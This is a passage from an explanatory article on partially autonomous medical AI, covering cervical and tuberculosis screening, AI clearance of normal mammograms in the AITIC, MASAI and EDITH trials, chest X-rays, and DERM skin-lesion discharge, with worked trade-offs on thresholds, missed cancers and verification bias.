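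Researchers have since worked with phone images from the start. *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images* (Hu, Mwanahamuntu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prospective study of the method in Zambia. Internal validation uses images from the same study that supplied the training images, so even an excellent result would not show how well the algorithm performs in another country's clinics or on a newer phone.

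### Treating on the same day

Clinics have good reason to want immediate results. *Automated analysis of digital medical images in cervical cancer screening* notes that results from a central laboratory can take weeks, and that a woman who has walked half a day to the clinic may not come back for them. If the nurse treats her during the same visit, no one drops out between the test and the treatment.

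But a false positive now leads to needless treatment. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 women, 20 of whom have precancer, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the top of the usual range for a nurse's inspection. It correctly flags 16 women and wrongly flags 196. The clinic could treat all 212 the same day, or it could first use a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and specificity. If it tests first, suppose that 30% of the women never return. The last column repeats the calculation for a clinic whose camera doesn't suit the software, which lowers specificity to 60%.

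| Approach | Precancers treated | Needless treatments | Needless treatments if the AI's specificity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the same day | 16 | 196 | 392 |
| Confirm first | 10 | 14 | 27 |

Same-day treatment reaches six more women with precancer, but adds about 31 needless treatments for each of them. By the threshold formula, it is the better choice only if a needless treatment does less than 1/31 as much harm as a needed one does good. That may be true, since destroying the tissue with heat or cold is quick, and cervical cancer is often fatal where there is no cancer hospital. If 70% of the women failed to return, same-day treatment would add about 16 needless treatments for each extra woman reached.

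The treatment can cause pain, bleeding and infection, and its benefit is smaller because some precancers would never have become cancer. It also destroys the tissue, so a laboratory can't examine it. If the AI flags what is actually an early cancer, the woman may unknowingly get too mild a treatment, and her clinicians won't know either.

The confirmatory test is most valuable when the software does worse than expected. In the example, the unsuitable camera causes 196 more needless treatments without a confirmatory test and about 14 with one. A programme that treats on the same day therefore needs much better evidence of specificity, from its own cameras and its own patients, than a programme that confirms first. (A drop in sensitivity is a different matter, since neither approach does anything for the women whom the AI clears.)

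As a middle course, the clinic could start with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer, and photograph only the women who test positive. A positive test doesn't confirm precancer, because most infections clear on their own, but precancer is more common among these women than among all women screened. If 10% of them had precancer, the same AI would lead to just over two needless treatments for each needed one, instead of twelve. According to WHO's statement, the new portable TB machines may be able to test for HPV as well.

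### Is weaker evidence acceptable where there is no doctor?

WHO endorsed TB software on low-certainty evidence, partly because trained readers were scarce. The numbers above provide a good argument for that decision. Suppose a district has an X-ray machine and sputum tests but nobody to read the images, and it doesn't know whether the software would catch 62% of local cases or 90%. Per 10,000 people, the programme would find about 40 cases at the lower figure and 59 at the higher. Without the programme, many of these people would stay undiagnosed and infect others. People flagged by mistake would have a sputum test. A bigger study could narrow the range, but people would die of TB while it ran, and the district should start screening whichever figure is correct.

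Falling prices strengthen the argument. In July 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative announced that it and the health agency Unitaid had reached agreements with two suppliers that cut annual software costs by up to 65% (CHAI, 2026). A district that can't recruit a radiologist may well be able to afford a licence, but the software still has to do better than whatever else the same money could buy, such as sputum tests for everyone with a cough.

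The argument works because the sputum test keeps the harm of a false alarm small. A shortage of doctors wouldn't justify same-day cervical treatment on equally uncertain evidence, since the difference between 80% and 60% specificity could decide whether the programme does more good than harm. The shortage also makes some errors worse, because a woman who bleeds after needless treatment may have no doctor to treat her.

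In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, an August 2026 preprint on sub-Saharan Africa, Brown and Yamoah raise an objection that accuracy can't answer. They argue that TB patients in Tanzania don't learn that an AI has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. They want every patient to have the AI's involvement explained in plain words in their own language, an explanation of the result, and a route to human review before the result takes effect.

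The preprint reports no patient interviews or clinic audits and presents its principles as hypotheses, so it is unclear how often patients go uninformed. But a health worker can explain in two sentences that a computer reads the X-ray and that anyone who develops a cough should come back even after a clear result. A lack of radiologists does not justify leaving that out. Some people would want to know. Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that people screened in Tondo found the process convenient, while community members had mixed views on whether such "high-tech" tools were reliable.

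A right to human review is harder to provide. Taken literally, it would stop a district with no one to read X-rays from screening unless it could send the images elsewhere. For someone with a high score, the sputum test is probably a better check than a second look at the X-ray. The programme could also offer the test to people with low scores who have symptoms, as happened in two of the South African studies. That is a workable substitute for human review for people who feel ill, but it does not help the large share of patients who have no symptoms.

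Brown and Yamoah also say that this way of using TB software severs the chain of accountability by design. This seems too strong, because someone chose the threshold. In Tondo, a person who scored 30 would have had a sputum test before the last threshold change but not after it. Whoever made that change should be able to give the reason for it and the expected number of missed cases, even though no clinician decided about that person individually. Keeping the developer's setting is also a choice, and in South Africa it would have missed 28 more cases in every 100 than a threshold of 5.

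The most damaging objection is that diagnosis may not lead to treatment. In TB TRIAGE+, 70 of the 78 people identified as having TB at enrolment (about 90%) were on treatment by day 56. This is much better than the follow-up rates for the diabetic eye test, but a routine programme may lack the staff and money that a trial has to follow people up. At a threshold of 5, the programme in the example finds 59 cases. If only 60% start treatment, it treats 35 people. With a threshold of 50 and the trial's follow-up rate, it would treat 36, using a fifth of the sputum tests. A district with a limited budget might therefore save more lives by paying someone to visit patients who haven't started treatment than by buying more test cartridges.

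## Clearing normal mammograms and chest X-rays without a reader

Tuberculosis programmes use software to clear people because they have too few radiologists. Breast screening programmes in richer countries have radiologists, but those radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, and in most European programmes two radiologists read every one. If an AI could safely clear even half of the normal images without a reader, a programme would need far fewer readers.

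In this form of partial autonomy, the AI scores every image and issues a final normal result for those below a threshold, and people read the rest. The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1990s, regulators licensed machines to read cervical smears and allowed laboratories to report the least suspicious slides as normal without a person checking them.

### Choosing the threshold

Most of the mammography software in these studies gives each examination a score, often from 1 to 10. A higher threshold for reading an examination leaves more images unread and more cancers undetected. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* reports this trade-off for 99,489 past examinations from Norway's screening programme, in which radiologists had found 688 cancers. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

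| Examinations cleared by the AI | Share of all examinations | Cancers missed | Extra examinations cleared per extra cancer missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 1–5 | 55.4% | 15 (2.2%) | 3,700 |
| Scores 1–7 | 70.8% | 21 (3.1%) | 2,550 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 for the densest breasts | 72.1% | 23 (3.3%) | 630 |
| Scores 1–7, or 1–9 for the two densest groups | 77.0% | 33 (4.8%) | 490 |

The imaginary health service in the earlier example would accept 2,000 extra readings to find one more cancer. With Norway's two readers per mammogram, moving the threshold from 5 to 7 saves about 5,100 readings for each extra cancer missed, so the service would make that change. It would reject the last two rows, which save only about 1,300 and 1,000 readings per extra cancer missed. The total share of cancers missed doesn't show how poor these last steps are, because it looks low in every row (4.8% at most).

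These figures include only the cancers that radiologists found. The AI may have given high scores to some that they missed.

An earlier feasibility study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, found a worse trade-off. A threshold of 5 cut reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers, and a threshold of 2 cut it by 17% and excluded 1%. A quarter of the study's 2,652 examinations showed cancer, because they came from experiments that compared radiologists with one another. The Norwegian figures are probably a better guide to screening, where cancer is rare.

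Some programmes use tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 such examinations from Norway. In that study, clearing the examinations with low AI scores would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

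The AI can also act alone on the highest scores. In a Danish simulation on 114,421 examinations, it cleared those with the lowest scores, recalled the women with the highest, and left the rest to two radiologists. Detection would have fallen from 6.91 to 6.81 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls from 2.53% to 2.06%. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) includes this simulation in a review of 13 studies. Where AI sorted the examinations, detection was about the same as with two radiologists and recalls were 11% lower. These results are encouraging, but most of the 13 studies were simulations on old images, and in one, MASAI, a radiologist read every examination.

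A threshold that works on old images may behave differently in a clinic. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (Chung, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers chose a threshold that should have flagged 14% of women as high-risk. In practice it flagged 29%. If scores drifted upwards like this in a clearance programme, radiologists would have more mammograms to read. If they drifted downwards, more women's mammograms would go unread than planned, and the first sign might be a fall in workload, which radiologists might welcome.

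### The AITIC trial

AITIC, a Spanish trial published in March 2026, tested this approach on women attending screening rather than on old images. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues enrolled 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. They assessed each woman's examination with two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, software called Transpara scored it from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without any reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help.

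OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives these results:

| Result | Two radiologists | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6%. It probably cut reading time by less, since normal images are quick to read. Reports of the trial conflict on whether the rise in recalls stayed within the limit the researchers had set in advance. Allegretto writes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it did, while OncoDaily reports that it did not.

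The AI strategy could find more cancer while leaving two-thirds of images unread only because radiologists had the AI's help with the images they did read. Of the 252 cancers that either strategy found, the AI strategy alone found 54 and the standard strategy alone found 24. Eleven of those 24 had scores of 7 or below, so nobody would have read their mammograms in the AI strategy. Radiologists read the other 13 with the AI's help and did not recall the women.

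The AI strategy gained 41 cancers (54 − 13) among the images that people read and lost 11 through clearance, so the gain isn't evidence that clearance improves detection. If a programme gave its radiologists AI for the high-scoring images and kept reading the low-scoring ones as before, on these figures it would find 239 cancers instead of 228. Finding the 11 extra cancers would take 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 each. Our imaginary health service would consider that too many, though another service might not.

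The two changes may be partly linked. Removing the low-scoring examinations raised the share of remaining examinations with a known cancer from about 8 per 1,000 to 21 per 1,000, which may have made the radiologists more willing to recall women. That could explain some of the extra cancers found and some of the extra recalls. Any effect of clearance on recalls would be indirect, because women whom the AI clears are not recalled.

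The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women, 30 of whom had cancer. It found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, but only 10% more invasive cancers, so part of the rise in detection may be overdiagnosis.

Nine of the 11 cancers missed by clearance were in tomosynthesis examinations, although fewer than half of the women had tomosynthesis. Based on Allegretto's workload figures for each type of image, clearance missed about one cancer for every 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations it cleared, against one for every 5,400 ordinary mammograms. The software may be weaker on tomosynthesis, or radiologists may find subtle cancers there that they would miss on an ordinary mammogram. Either way, clearance misses more cancers where radiologists perform better. The figure for ordinary mammograms is based on only two cancers, so the true rate could easily be three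 times as high.

A programme should therefore set a separate threshold for each type of image. In recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging (*ESR Essentials*, 2025), Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, but said radiologists may use it as an aid.

### Women whom nobody else would have read

In AITIC's paired design, both strategies assess the same woman, so every difference in results comes from the strategies. If researchers compare two separate groups instead, one group may happen to have more cancer. A paired trial also needs fewer women to detect a difference.

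The disadvantage is that no woman in AITIC depended on the AI. Suppose the software gave a woman a score of 3, but the two radiologists in the standard strategy saw a small shadow and recalled her. A biopsy found cancer, and she was treated. The trial counts her cancer as one that clearance would have missed, but it can't show how the miss would have affected her. She might have found a lump eight months later, with the cancer in her lymph nodes. The cancer might still have been small when the next screening found it two years later, or it might never have caused her any trouble.

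The trial also could not use interval cancers to compare the strategies, because a cancer that both missed can't be attributed to one or the other. If both had cleared a woman who developed a lump a year later, her cancer would count equally against each.

Some failures might occur only when no radiologist reads the images. A radiologist who sees a blurred or badly positioned mammogram can ask for another. If the AI gives that image a low score and nobody opens it, the woman is told she is well based on an image that may not show the whole breast. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes Elías-Cabot and colleagues as calling automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance "necessary steps" before any programme adopts their workflow.

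*ScreenTrustCAD*, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, has the same limitation. Radiologists read the mammograms too, so no woman was cleared or recalled on the AI's decision alone. Sossavi and colleagues report that if the AI had decided every case alone, it would have found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for two radiologists, and would have recalled 1.55% of women instead of 2.93%.

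To observe those consequences, researchers would have to assign women at random either to AI clearance or to ordinary reading, and then wait.

### Interval cancers and the MASAI trial

Interval cancers are the best available evidence of what a screening programme misses. They are often more aggressive or advanced than cancers found at screening, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), and an estimated 20–30% of them were visible on the previous mammogram. They also help separate useful detection from overdiagnosis. If a new method finds more cancers that would soon have caused symptoms, the number of interval cancers should fall, but it should stay the same if the extra cancers would never have caused symptoms.

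MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, randomised 105,934 women at four sites to reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI, and followed them for two years. The AI, also Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. For scores of 1 to 7, one radiologist read the mammogram without any marks from the AI. For 8 and 9, one radiologist read it with the marks, and for 10, two radiologists read it with the marks.

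| Result | Two radiologists | Reading with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 (93 women) | 1.55 (82 women) |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates was 0.65 to 1.18 (HealthDay, 2026), so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The press release that ecancer reproduces therefore overstates the evidence by presenting the reduction as established. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the result met that standard (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but the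 trial was too small to compare types of cancer formally.

MASAI is therefore strong evidence that a programme can drop the second reader for most women. It doesn't prove that AI can clear mammograms without a reader, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those with the lowest scores. Any cancers the radiologist found in the low-scoring mammograms count among the trial's successes. Jessie Gommers, the first author, said in the same press release that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

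AITIC gives a rough idea of how much that reader could matter. Clearance in Spain missed 11 cancers among 31,301 women. At the same rate, it would have missed about 19 among the 53,043 women in MASAI's AI group. If all 19 had surfaced within two years, the group would have had 101 interval cancers instead of 82, more than the 93 in the other group. But most of the cancers missed in Spain were on tomosynthesis exams, and MASAI used ordinary mammograms. At the Spanish rate for ordinary mammograms, clearance would have missed about 6, for a total of 88, still below 93. Some missed cancers would also take longer than two years to surface. The calculation can't settle whether clearance is safe, but it does show that a handful of missed cancers could change the answer.

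### The EDITH trial

In November 2026, the NHS began recruiting for EDITH, which it describes as the world's largest trial of AI-assisted breast screening. According to its entry in the trial registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 UK centres. Each day's clinic is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

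- Two experts read each mammogram, as now.
- One expert reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers that the expert may have missed.
- The AI scores the mammogram first. One expert reads those with a low likelihood of cancer, and two read those with a high likelihood.

If the readers disagree, or the AI's score is very high, one or more further experts decide. Two human readers review images the AI can't handle, for example because of breast implants.

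None of the three arrangements clears anyone without a reader. In NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, Peter Johnson, the NHS's clinical director for cancer, promises that "every scan will still be seen by a specialist". The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women the same, warns them that AI may lead to more recalls, and explains how to opt out.

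In EDITH, an AI arrangement will count as no worse than present practice only if it causes at most 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. In AITIC, the AI strategy caused 7 extra recalls per 1,000 women overall, and 13 per 1,000 among those who had ordinary mammograms. The two countries' programmes differ, but the gap suggests that AI's effect on human readers could decide EDITH's outcome.

EDITH's first results will come before the researchers have counted interval cancers, because British women wait three years between screenings. The long wait also makes a wrong clearance more dangerous than in Spain or Sweden, where women return after about two years.

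The Royal College of Radiologists, which represents the doctors who would read fewer images, welcomed the trial with reservations. Its president, Stephen Harden, said in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that the research could show how AI can act as "a second pair of eyes" but would not be a quick fix. He warned that over 20% of breast radiologists will reach retirement by 2030, while growth in their numbers over the past five years has averaged only 2%. His predecessor, Katharine Halliday, had been firmer in the *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, saying that "expert clinical oversight will be essential".

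The shortage of radiologists is usually given as a reason for clearance, but it will be a somewhat weaker reason if EDITH succeeds. Having two readers for each of 1,000 mammograms means 2,000 readings. If the AI gives 640 of those mammograms a low score, using one reader for them reduces the total to 1,360, and using none reduces it to 720. Moving from two readers to one therefore achieves half of the saving, and MASAI's results suggest that this step is safe.

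A programme with one reader per image needs better evidence for clearance than a programme with two. Clearance in AITIC saved about 3,600 readings per missed cancer compared with two readers. If a single radiologist had been reading those images and would have found all 11 cancers, clearance would save only about 1,800 readings per missed cancer. That is below the imaginary health service's threshold of 2,000, so the service would keep its reader. If the radiologist would have found only 8 of the 11, the figure would be about 2,500, and the service would clear the images without a reader.

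EDITH could supply much of that evidence without leaving any mammogram unread. In the third arrangement, one expert reads each low-scoring mammogram, knowing that the AI rated it low-risk. The records should show how many cancers those experts find and how many they miss. If they find almost none among a hundred thousand women, a randomised trial of clearance would be easy to justify. But the experts may look less carefully at images they know the AI rated low-risk, so a low count could partly reflect automation bias. Researchers could test this by giving some of the images to readers who don't know the score.

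For now, a programme with enough radiologists to have one read each low-scoring mammogram has little reason to stop doing so. Clearing mammograms without a reader is easier to defend where radiologists are so scarce that women wait months for results, or where the alternative is to screen fewer women. Even there, the programme would need a threshold tested on its own machines, checks on image quality, and a way to trace women who later develop cancer. Schiaffino and colleagues, who wrote before MASAI's final results appeared, are more cautious. They said that AI in breast imaging is for now an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may always overrule.

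### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, the European-certified system described earlier, applies the same idea to chest X-rays. Clearing chest X-rays is considerably harder to do safely and to test than clearing mammograms.

Radiologists check a mammogram only for signs of breast cancer, but a normal report on a chest X-ray implies that there is no tumour, pneumonia, collapsed lung, fluid around the lungs, enlarged heart, broken rib or any of many other conditions. Suppose the software checks for 20 conditions, and each check wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. If the errors were independent, only 54% of healthy people would pass all 20 checks (0.97^20). With 40 conditions, only 30% would pass. The developer can relax the checks to clear more people, but then the software misses more disease.

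High overall sensitivity can also hide dangerously low sensitivity for a particular condition. If 20 of 1,000 abnormal X-rays show a small lung tumour, a system that misses half of the tumours but nothing else still has an overall sensitivity of 99%. Researchers therefore have to test each condition separately, which requires a very large number of X-rays for rare conditions. Even if the software catches all 60 cases of a disease in a test, its true sensitivity for that disease could still be as low as about 95%. If the disease appears on one X-ray in 1,000, collecting those 60 cases takes about 60,000 X-rays.

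It is harder to confirm that a chest X-ray was really normal than to confirm that a mammogram was. A breast screening programme can check its results against biopsies, cancer registries and the next round of mammograms. No single later test confirms that a chest is normal, so studies may have to rely on the opinions of several radiologists. Most patients also have no further X-ray scheduled, so chest imaging has no close equivalent to the interval cancer rate for measuring what the software missed.

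Unlike most women who have screening mammograms, most people who have a chest X-ray in hospital have symptoms. Their doctor can order a scan if the X-ray doesn't explain the symptoms, but might also stop looking for a cause after an unexpected normal report. A man with a persistent cough might go home with an inhaler when he has a tumour behind his heart, where it shows up poorly on an X-ray.

The saving may also be smaller, because a smaller share of X-rays are normal in a hospital than in a screening clinic. Clearance probably makes most sense for groups in which nearly everyone is healthy, such as people who need an X-ray for a visa or a new job, and less sense for an emergency department, where the workload is heaviest but a missed collapsed lung can kill within hours. ChestLink's certification is therefore not enough to decide where a hospital should use it. That decision also requires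 a count of missed disease in each setting, broken down by condition.

### Speeding up tests for women at high risk

An AI score can also help patients while a radiologist still reads every image. Chung and colleagues tested this at a San Francisco hospital where most patients have public insurance or none. In most American clinics, a radiologist reads mammograms after the women have left. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious has to come back for more images and perhaps again for a biopsy. Some women find it hard to take time off work or arrange transport for these visits.

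Mirai, a free AI model, estimated each woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year while she was still in the building. On certain days, the researchers offered women in roughly the top tenth an immediate reading and, if necessary, further tests the same day. One hundred women accepted. Their median wait for a result was 13 minutes, compared with just over three hours for high-risk women on other days. The typical wait for completed diagnostic tests fell from about 36 days to just over an hour. Among women who turned out to have cancer, the median time to a biopsy fell from 74 days to 6, although only six women in the fast group had cancer.

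The comparison was not randomised, and women who agreed to stay may also have been easier to book for a biopsy. Radiologists asked for more tests in 31% of the women in the fast group, compared with 21.5% of the high-risk women on other days. Chung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may recall more readily when they know that a woman is at high risk and she is still in the clinic. The AI may therefore have led to some needless tests, even though it made no diagnosis.

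The risk to the other women was small because the hospital kept reading their mammograms as before. They waited no longer for their results than women did on days without the fast service, so reordering the queue didn't cause delays, which are its main danger.

The same scores would have been unsafe for clearing mammograms without a reader. Radiologists found 25 cancers among the 4,145 women screened during the study, and only 17 were in women Mirai had flagged. If the hospital had treated the unflagged women as normal, it would have cleared eight women with cancer, about a third of the total. Mirai's threshold was not meant for clearance, and a much lower one would have caught more of the eight.

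## Skin cancer: discharging patients on the AI's decision alone

Unlike most women who attend breast screening, a man with a changing mole has reason to suspect cancer, and by the time he reaches a hospital skin clinic, his GP suspects it too. Testing him is therefore early detection rather than population screening. If an AI wrongly clears him, the search for cancer stops, and he may be slower to ask for help again. However, he can see the mole and may notice that it is still growing, which is an advantage over a woman with a missed breast tumour.

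GPs in England sent more than 650,000 people to hospital on the urgent skin cancer pathway in 2023–24. About 120,000 of them waited longer than the 28-day target to have cancer diagnosed or ruled out, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. Only about 6% of urgent referrals lead to a confirmed diagnosis of skin cancer, as Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral*, an independent assessment for the NHS. Software that could safely discharge even a third of the patients without skin cancer would free a lot of dermatologists' time.

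The harm from missing a skin cancer depends on its type. Almost everyone with stage 1 melanoma survives at least five years, but only 30% of people with stage 4 do. Squamous cell carcinoma spreads in up to 5% of cases. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common type, rarely spreads or kills, but it can destroy the surrounding skin and bone if untreated.

### From photograph to discharge

The NHS uses DERM, a system made by the London company Skin Analytics. Suppose a GP refers a 60-year-old man with a dark patch on his forearm. At a hospital or community clinic, a photographer or healthcare assistant takes a picture of the patch with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying attachment that shows structures just under the surface of the skin.

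DERM checks that the picture is dermoscopic and clear enough to assess. It then puts the patch into one of seven classes: melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma, basal cell carcinoma, two kinds of pre-cancer, atypical mole, or benign. According to NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and tests, DERM chooses the most serious class when a patch has features of more than one, so a patch that looks partly like an age spot and partly like a melanoma is classed as a melanoma.

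If the result is benign, the man leaves the urgent pathway with advice to come back if the patch changes. For any other result, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do, so the arrangement is only partially autonomous.

Choosing the most serious class makes DERM cautious. In Walton and colleagues' analysis of data from Birmingham and London, DERM detected 96.1% of cancers with a specificity of 65.4%. It would have sent about 48% of lesions to a dermatologist, and nearly two-thirds of those were benign. In a separate study of an earlier version, DERM recognised 44% of benign lesions, while dermatologists seeing patients in person recognised 74%. Both mislabelled 6–7% of the other lesions as benign. The case for DERM therefore depends more on saving dermatologists' time than on diagnosing better than they do.

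DERM also can't assess every lesion. Studies have excluded many lesions that were very large, under a nail, on the palms or soles, or covered by hair or a tattoo. At two NHS sites, 17% and 25% of cases did not get a DERM assessment.

### NICE's conditional recommendation

DERM has European certification as a Class III medical device, the highest risk class, which also includes pacemakers. The class reflects how much harm a device could do and how closely an outside body must check it, not how accurate the device is.

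In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM for use in the NHS for three years while the company collects more evidence. Hospitals can use it autonomously or with a "second read", in which a dermatologist checks the lesions that DERM has classified as benign. People with black or brown skin should always have the second read. NICE may withdraw the recommendation if the company doesn't provide the evidence. In its draft guidance, the NICE committee had been more cautious and called for more research.

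NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) sets out what the company that makes DERM must provide before the committee can recommend routine use. The company must report how accurate DERM is in black and brown skin, how many lesions it can assess, and how it affects referrals, biopsies, costs and the time to a diagnosis. NICE wants data from autonomous use as well as from use with a second read.

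In March 2026, NICE downgraded the comparison of DERM's accuracy with teledermatology from essential to supporting evidence. In teledermatology, a dermatologist assesses the photographs remotely. NICE considers the existing indirect evidence good, but I think the change was a mistake. Teledermatology is the most realistic alternative to DERM because the photographs have already been taken when the software runs. Walton and colleagues concluded that the value of AI would stay uncertain without such a comparison.

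### The study of 8,391 patients

Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented results from two hospital sites at a dermatology congress in Vienna that ended on 3 October 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through the autonomous pathway and that 86% consented to let the AI decide. (HealthDay doesn't name the software, but Skin Analytics lists the study among its own news.)

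| Outcome | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposed discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Patient went home on the AI's decision | 31% | 25% |
| Remote dermatologist discharged the patient | 24% | 25% |

HealthDay attributes the gap between the first two rows to exclusions. Patient refusals may explain much of it, since 86% of 37% is about 32%, and 86% of 32% is about 28%.

Between 26% and 29% of patients had a biopsy, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. The lower rate is an improvement only if both pathways found the same share of cancers, because missing more cancers can also reduce the number of biopsies.

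Thomas and colleagues estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time, a 62% gain in capacity. That is about 20 minutes per patient, but the comparison is again with face-to-face care, so it includes the time saved by reviewing photographs instead of seeing patients. The AI alone discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 people. If a dermatologist would have taken five minutes to review each patient's photographs, skipping that review saved only about 200 hours. Autonomy may have saved more by reducing routine follow-up, which 12% of patients had, compared with 27% under standard teledermatology.

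Extra capacity also doesn't guarantee shorter waits. Carson, Fleming and colleagues, in *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, compared public data from 24 NHS trusts before and after the trusts introduced an AI triage system. The share of patients who waited more than 28 days didn't consistently improve, and at some trusts it got worse. Hospitals might have spent the freed time on other patients, or referrals might have grown faster than capacity. Skin Analytics (2026) expects a rollout to all 18 trusts in south-east England, starting this autumn, to release 13,500 consultant hours a year, but that figure comes from a model.

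HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes "within available follow-up". That is weak reassurance, because a missed melanoma can take months or years to cause obvious harm. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly funded the study.

### What consent shows

NHS England recommends that patients give informed consent before DERM analyses their photographs, and it gives hospitals a template consent form. The 86% figure suggests that most people will accept an autonomous decision when a hospital offers one, but it doesn't show that they think the software is as good as a doctor.

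In an earlier study, 266 patients answered a questionnaire about DERM, a response rate of 38%. They were positive about AI that helps doctors and more cautious about AI that replaces them. Most would still rather have a computer assess their lesion than wait weeks for a dermatologist, so patients may consent partly to avoid the wait. A fairer test would offer them a choice between the AI and a dermatologist with the same wait. At the least, the one in seven who refuse the AI shouldn't lose their place in the queue.

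Dermatologists are more sceptical than patients. Only 17% of the consultants who answered a survey in Leicestershire agreed that lesions DERM classified as benign needed no review by a dermatologist. The British Association of Dermatologists recommends that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until more evidence exists, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Dermatologists have a professional interest in requiring their own input, but they also treat the cancers that others miss.

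### Cancers that nobody looks for

A biopsy is the most reliable way to tell whether a lesion is cancer, but a patient the AI sends home doesn't have one. If he has cancer, the mistake is discovered only if he seeks care again, which may be years later or at a different hospital. Meanwhile, he is recorded as correctly discharged. This distortion, called verification bias, arises when the first test's result determines who gets the definitive test.

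Suppose the AI sees 100 cancers and catches 90. If none of the other ten patients ever comes back, the hospital knows of 90 cancers, all caught, and the AI appears to have a sensitivity of 100%. If five come back, it appears to have caught 90 of 95, or 95%. In general,

Measured sensitivity = s ÷ [s + f × (1 − s)]

where s is the true sensitivity and f is the share of missed cancers that come to light. The worse the follow-up, the better the AI looks.

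Having a dermatologist check the lesions that the AI classifies as benign reduces this bias. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics, did this in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Cancer | Confirmed cases | Sensitivity | Cases missed |
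|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 96.9% | 59 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 98.1% | 44 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 97.9% | 114 |

These results are good, and more believable than the 100% melanoma detection rate that EADV's *Delving deeper into the potential of AI* reported in 2023 from a smaller group of patients. The figures are probably still a little too high. More than a fifth of the lesions had no confirmed diagnosis. The second reader looks at photographs rather than the patient, and if both the reader and the AI mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, nobody does a biopsy and the AI's answer counts as correct.

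Skin Analytics tells the public that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". This figure is the negative predictive value from the same data, and it means that one in every 200 lesions DERM clears is a known cancer. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of cancers caught, which is about 97.7%. At a rate of one in 200, DERM would have sent home 10 to 13 people with cancer in the study presented in Vienna, about half of them with melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. A short follow-up could easily miss that many cases.

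Most of the other evidence also depends on Skin Analytics. Its staff co-wrote all the DERM studies that Walton and colleagues reviewed, and it supplied the data behind the 96.1% sensitivity. Walton and colleagues therefore called for independent evaluations. One option is to match discharged patients against England's national cancer registry, which NICE suggests as a data source. After a few years, this would show melanomas that other hospitals had diagnosed.

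### Whether to keep the second read

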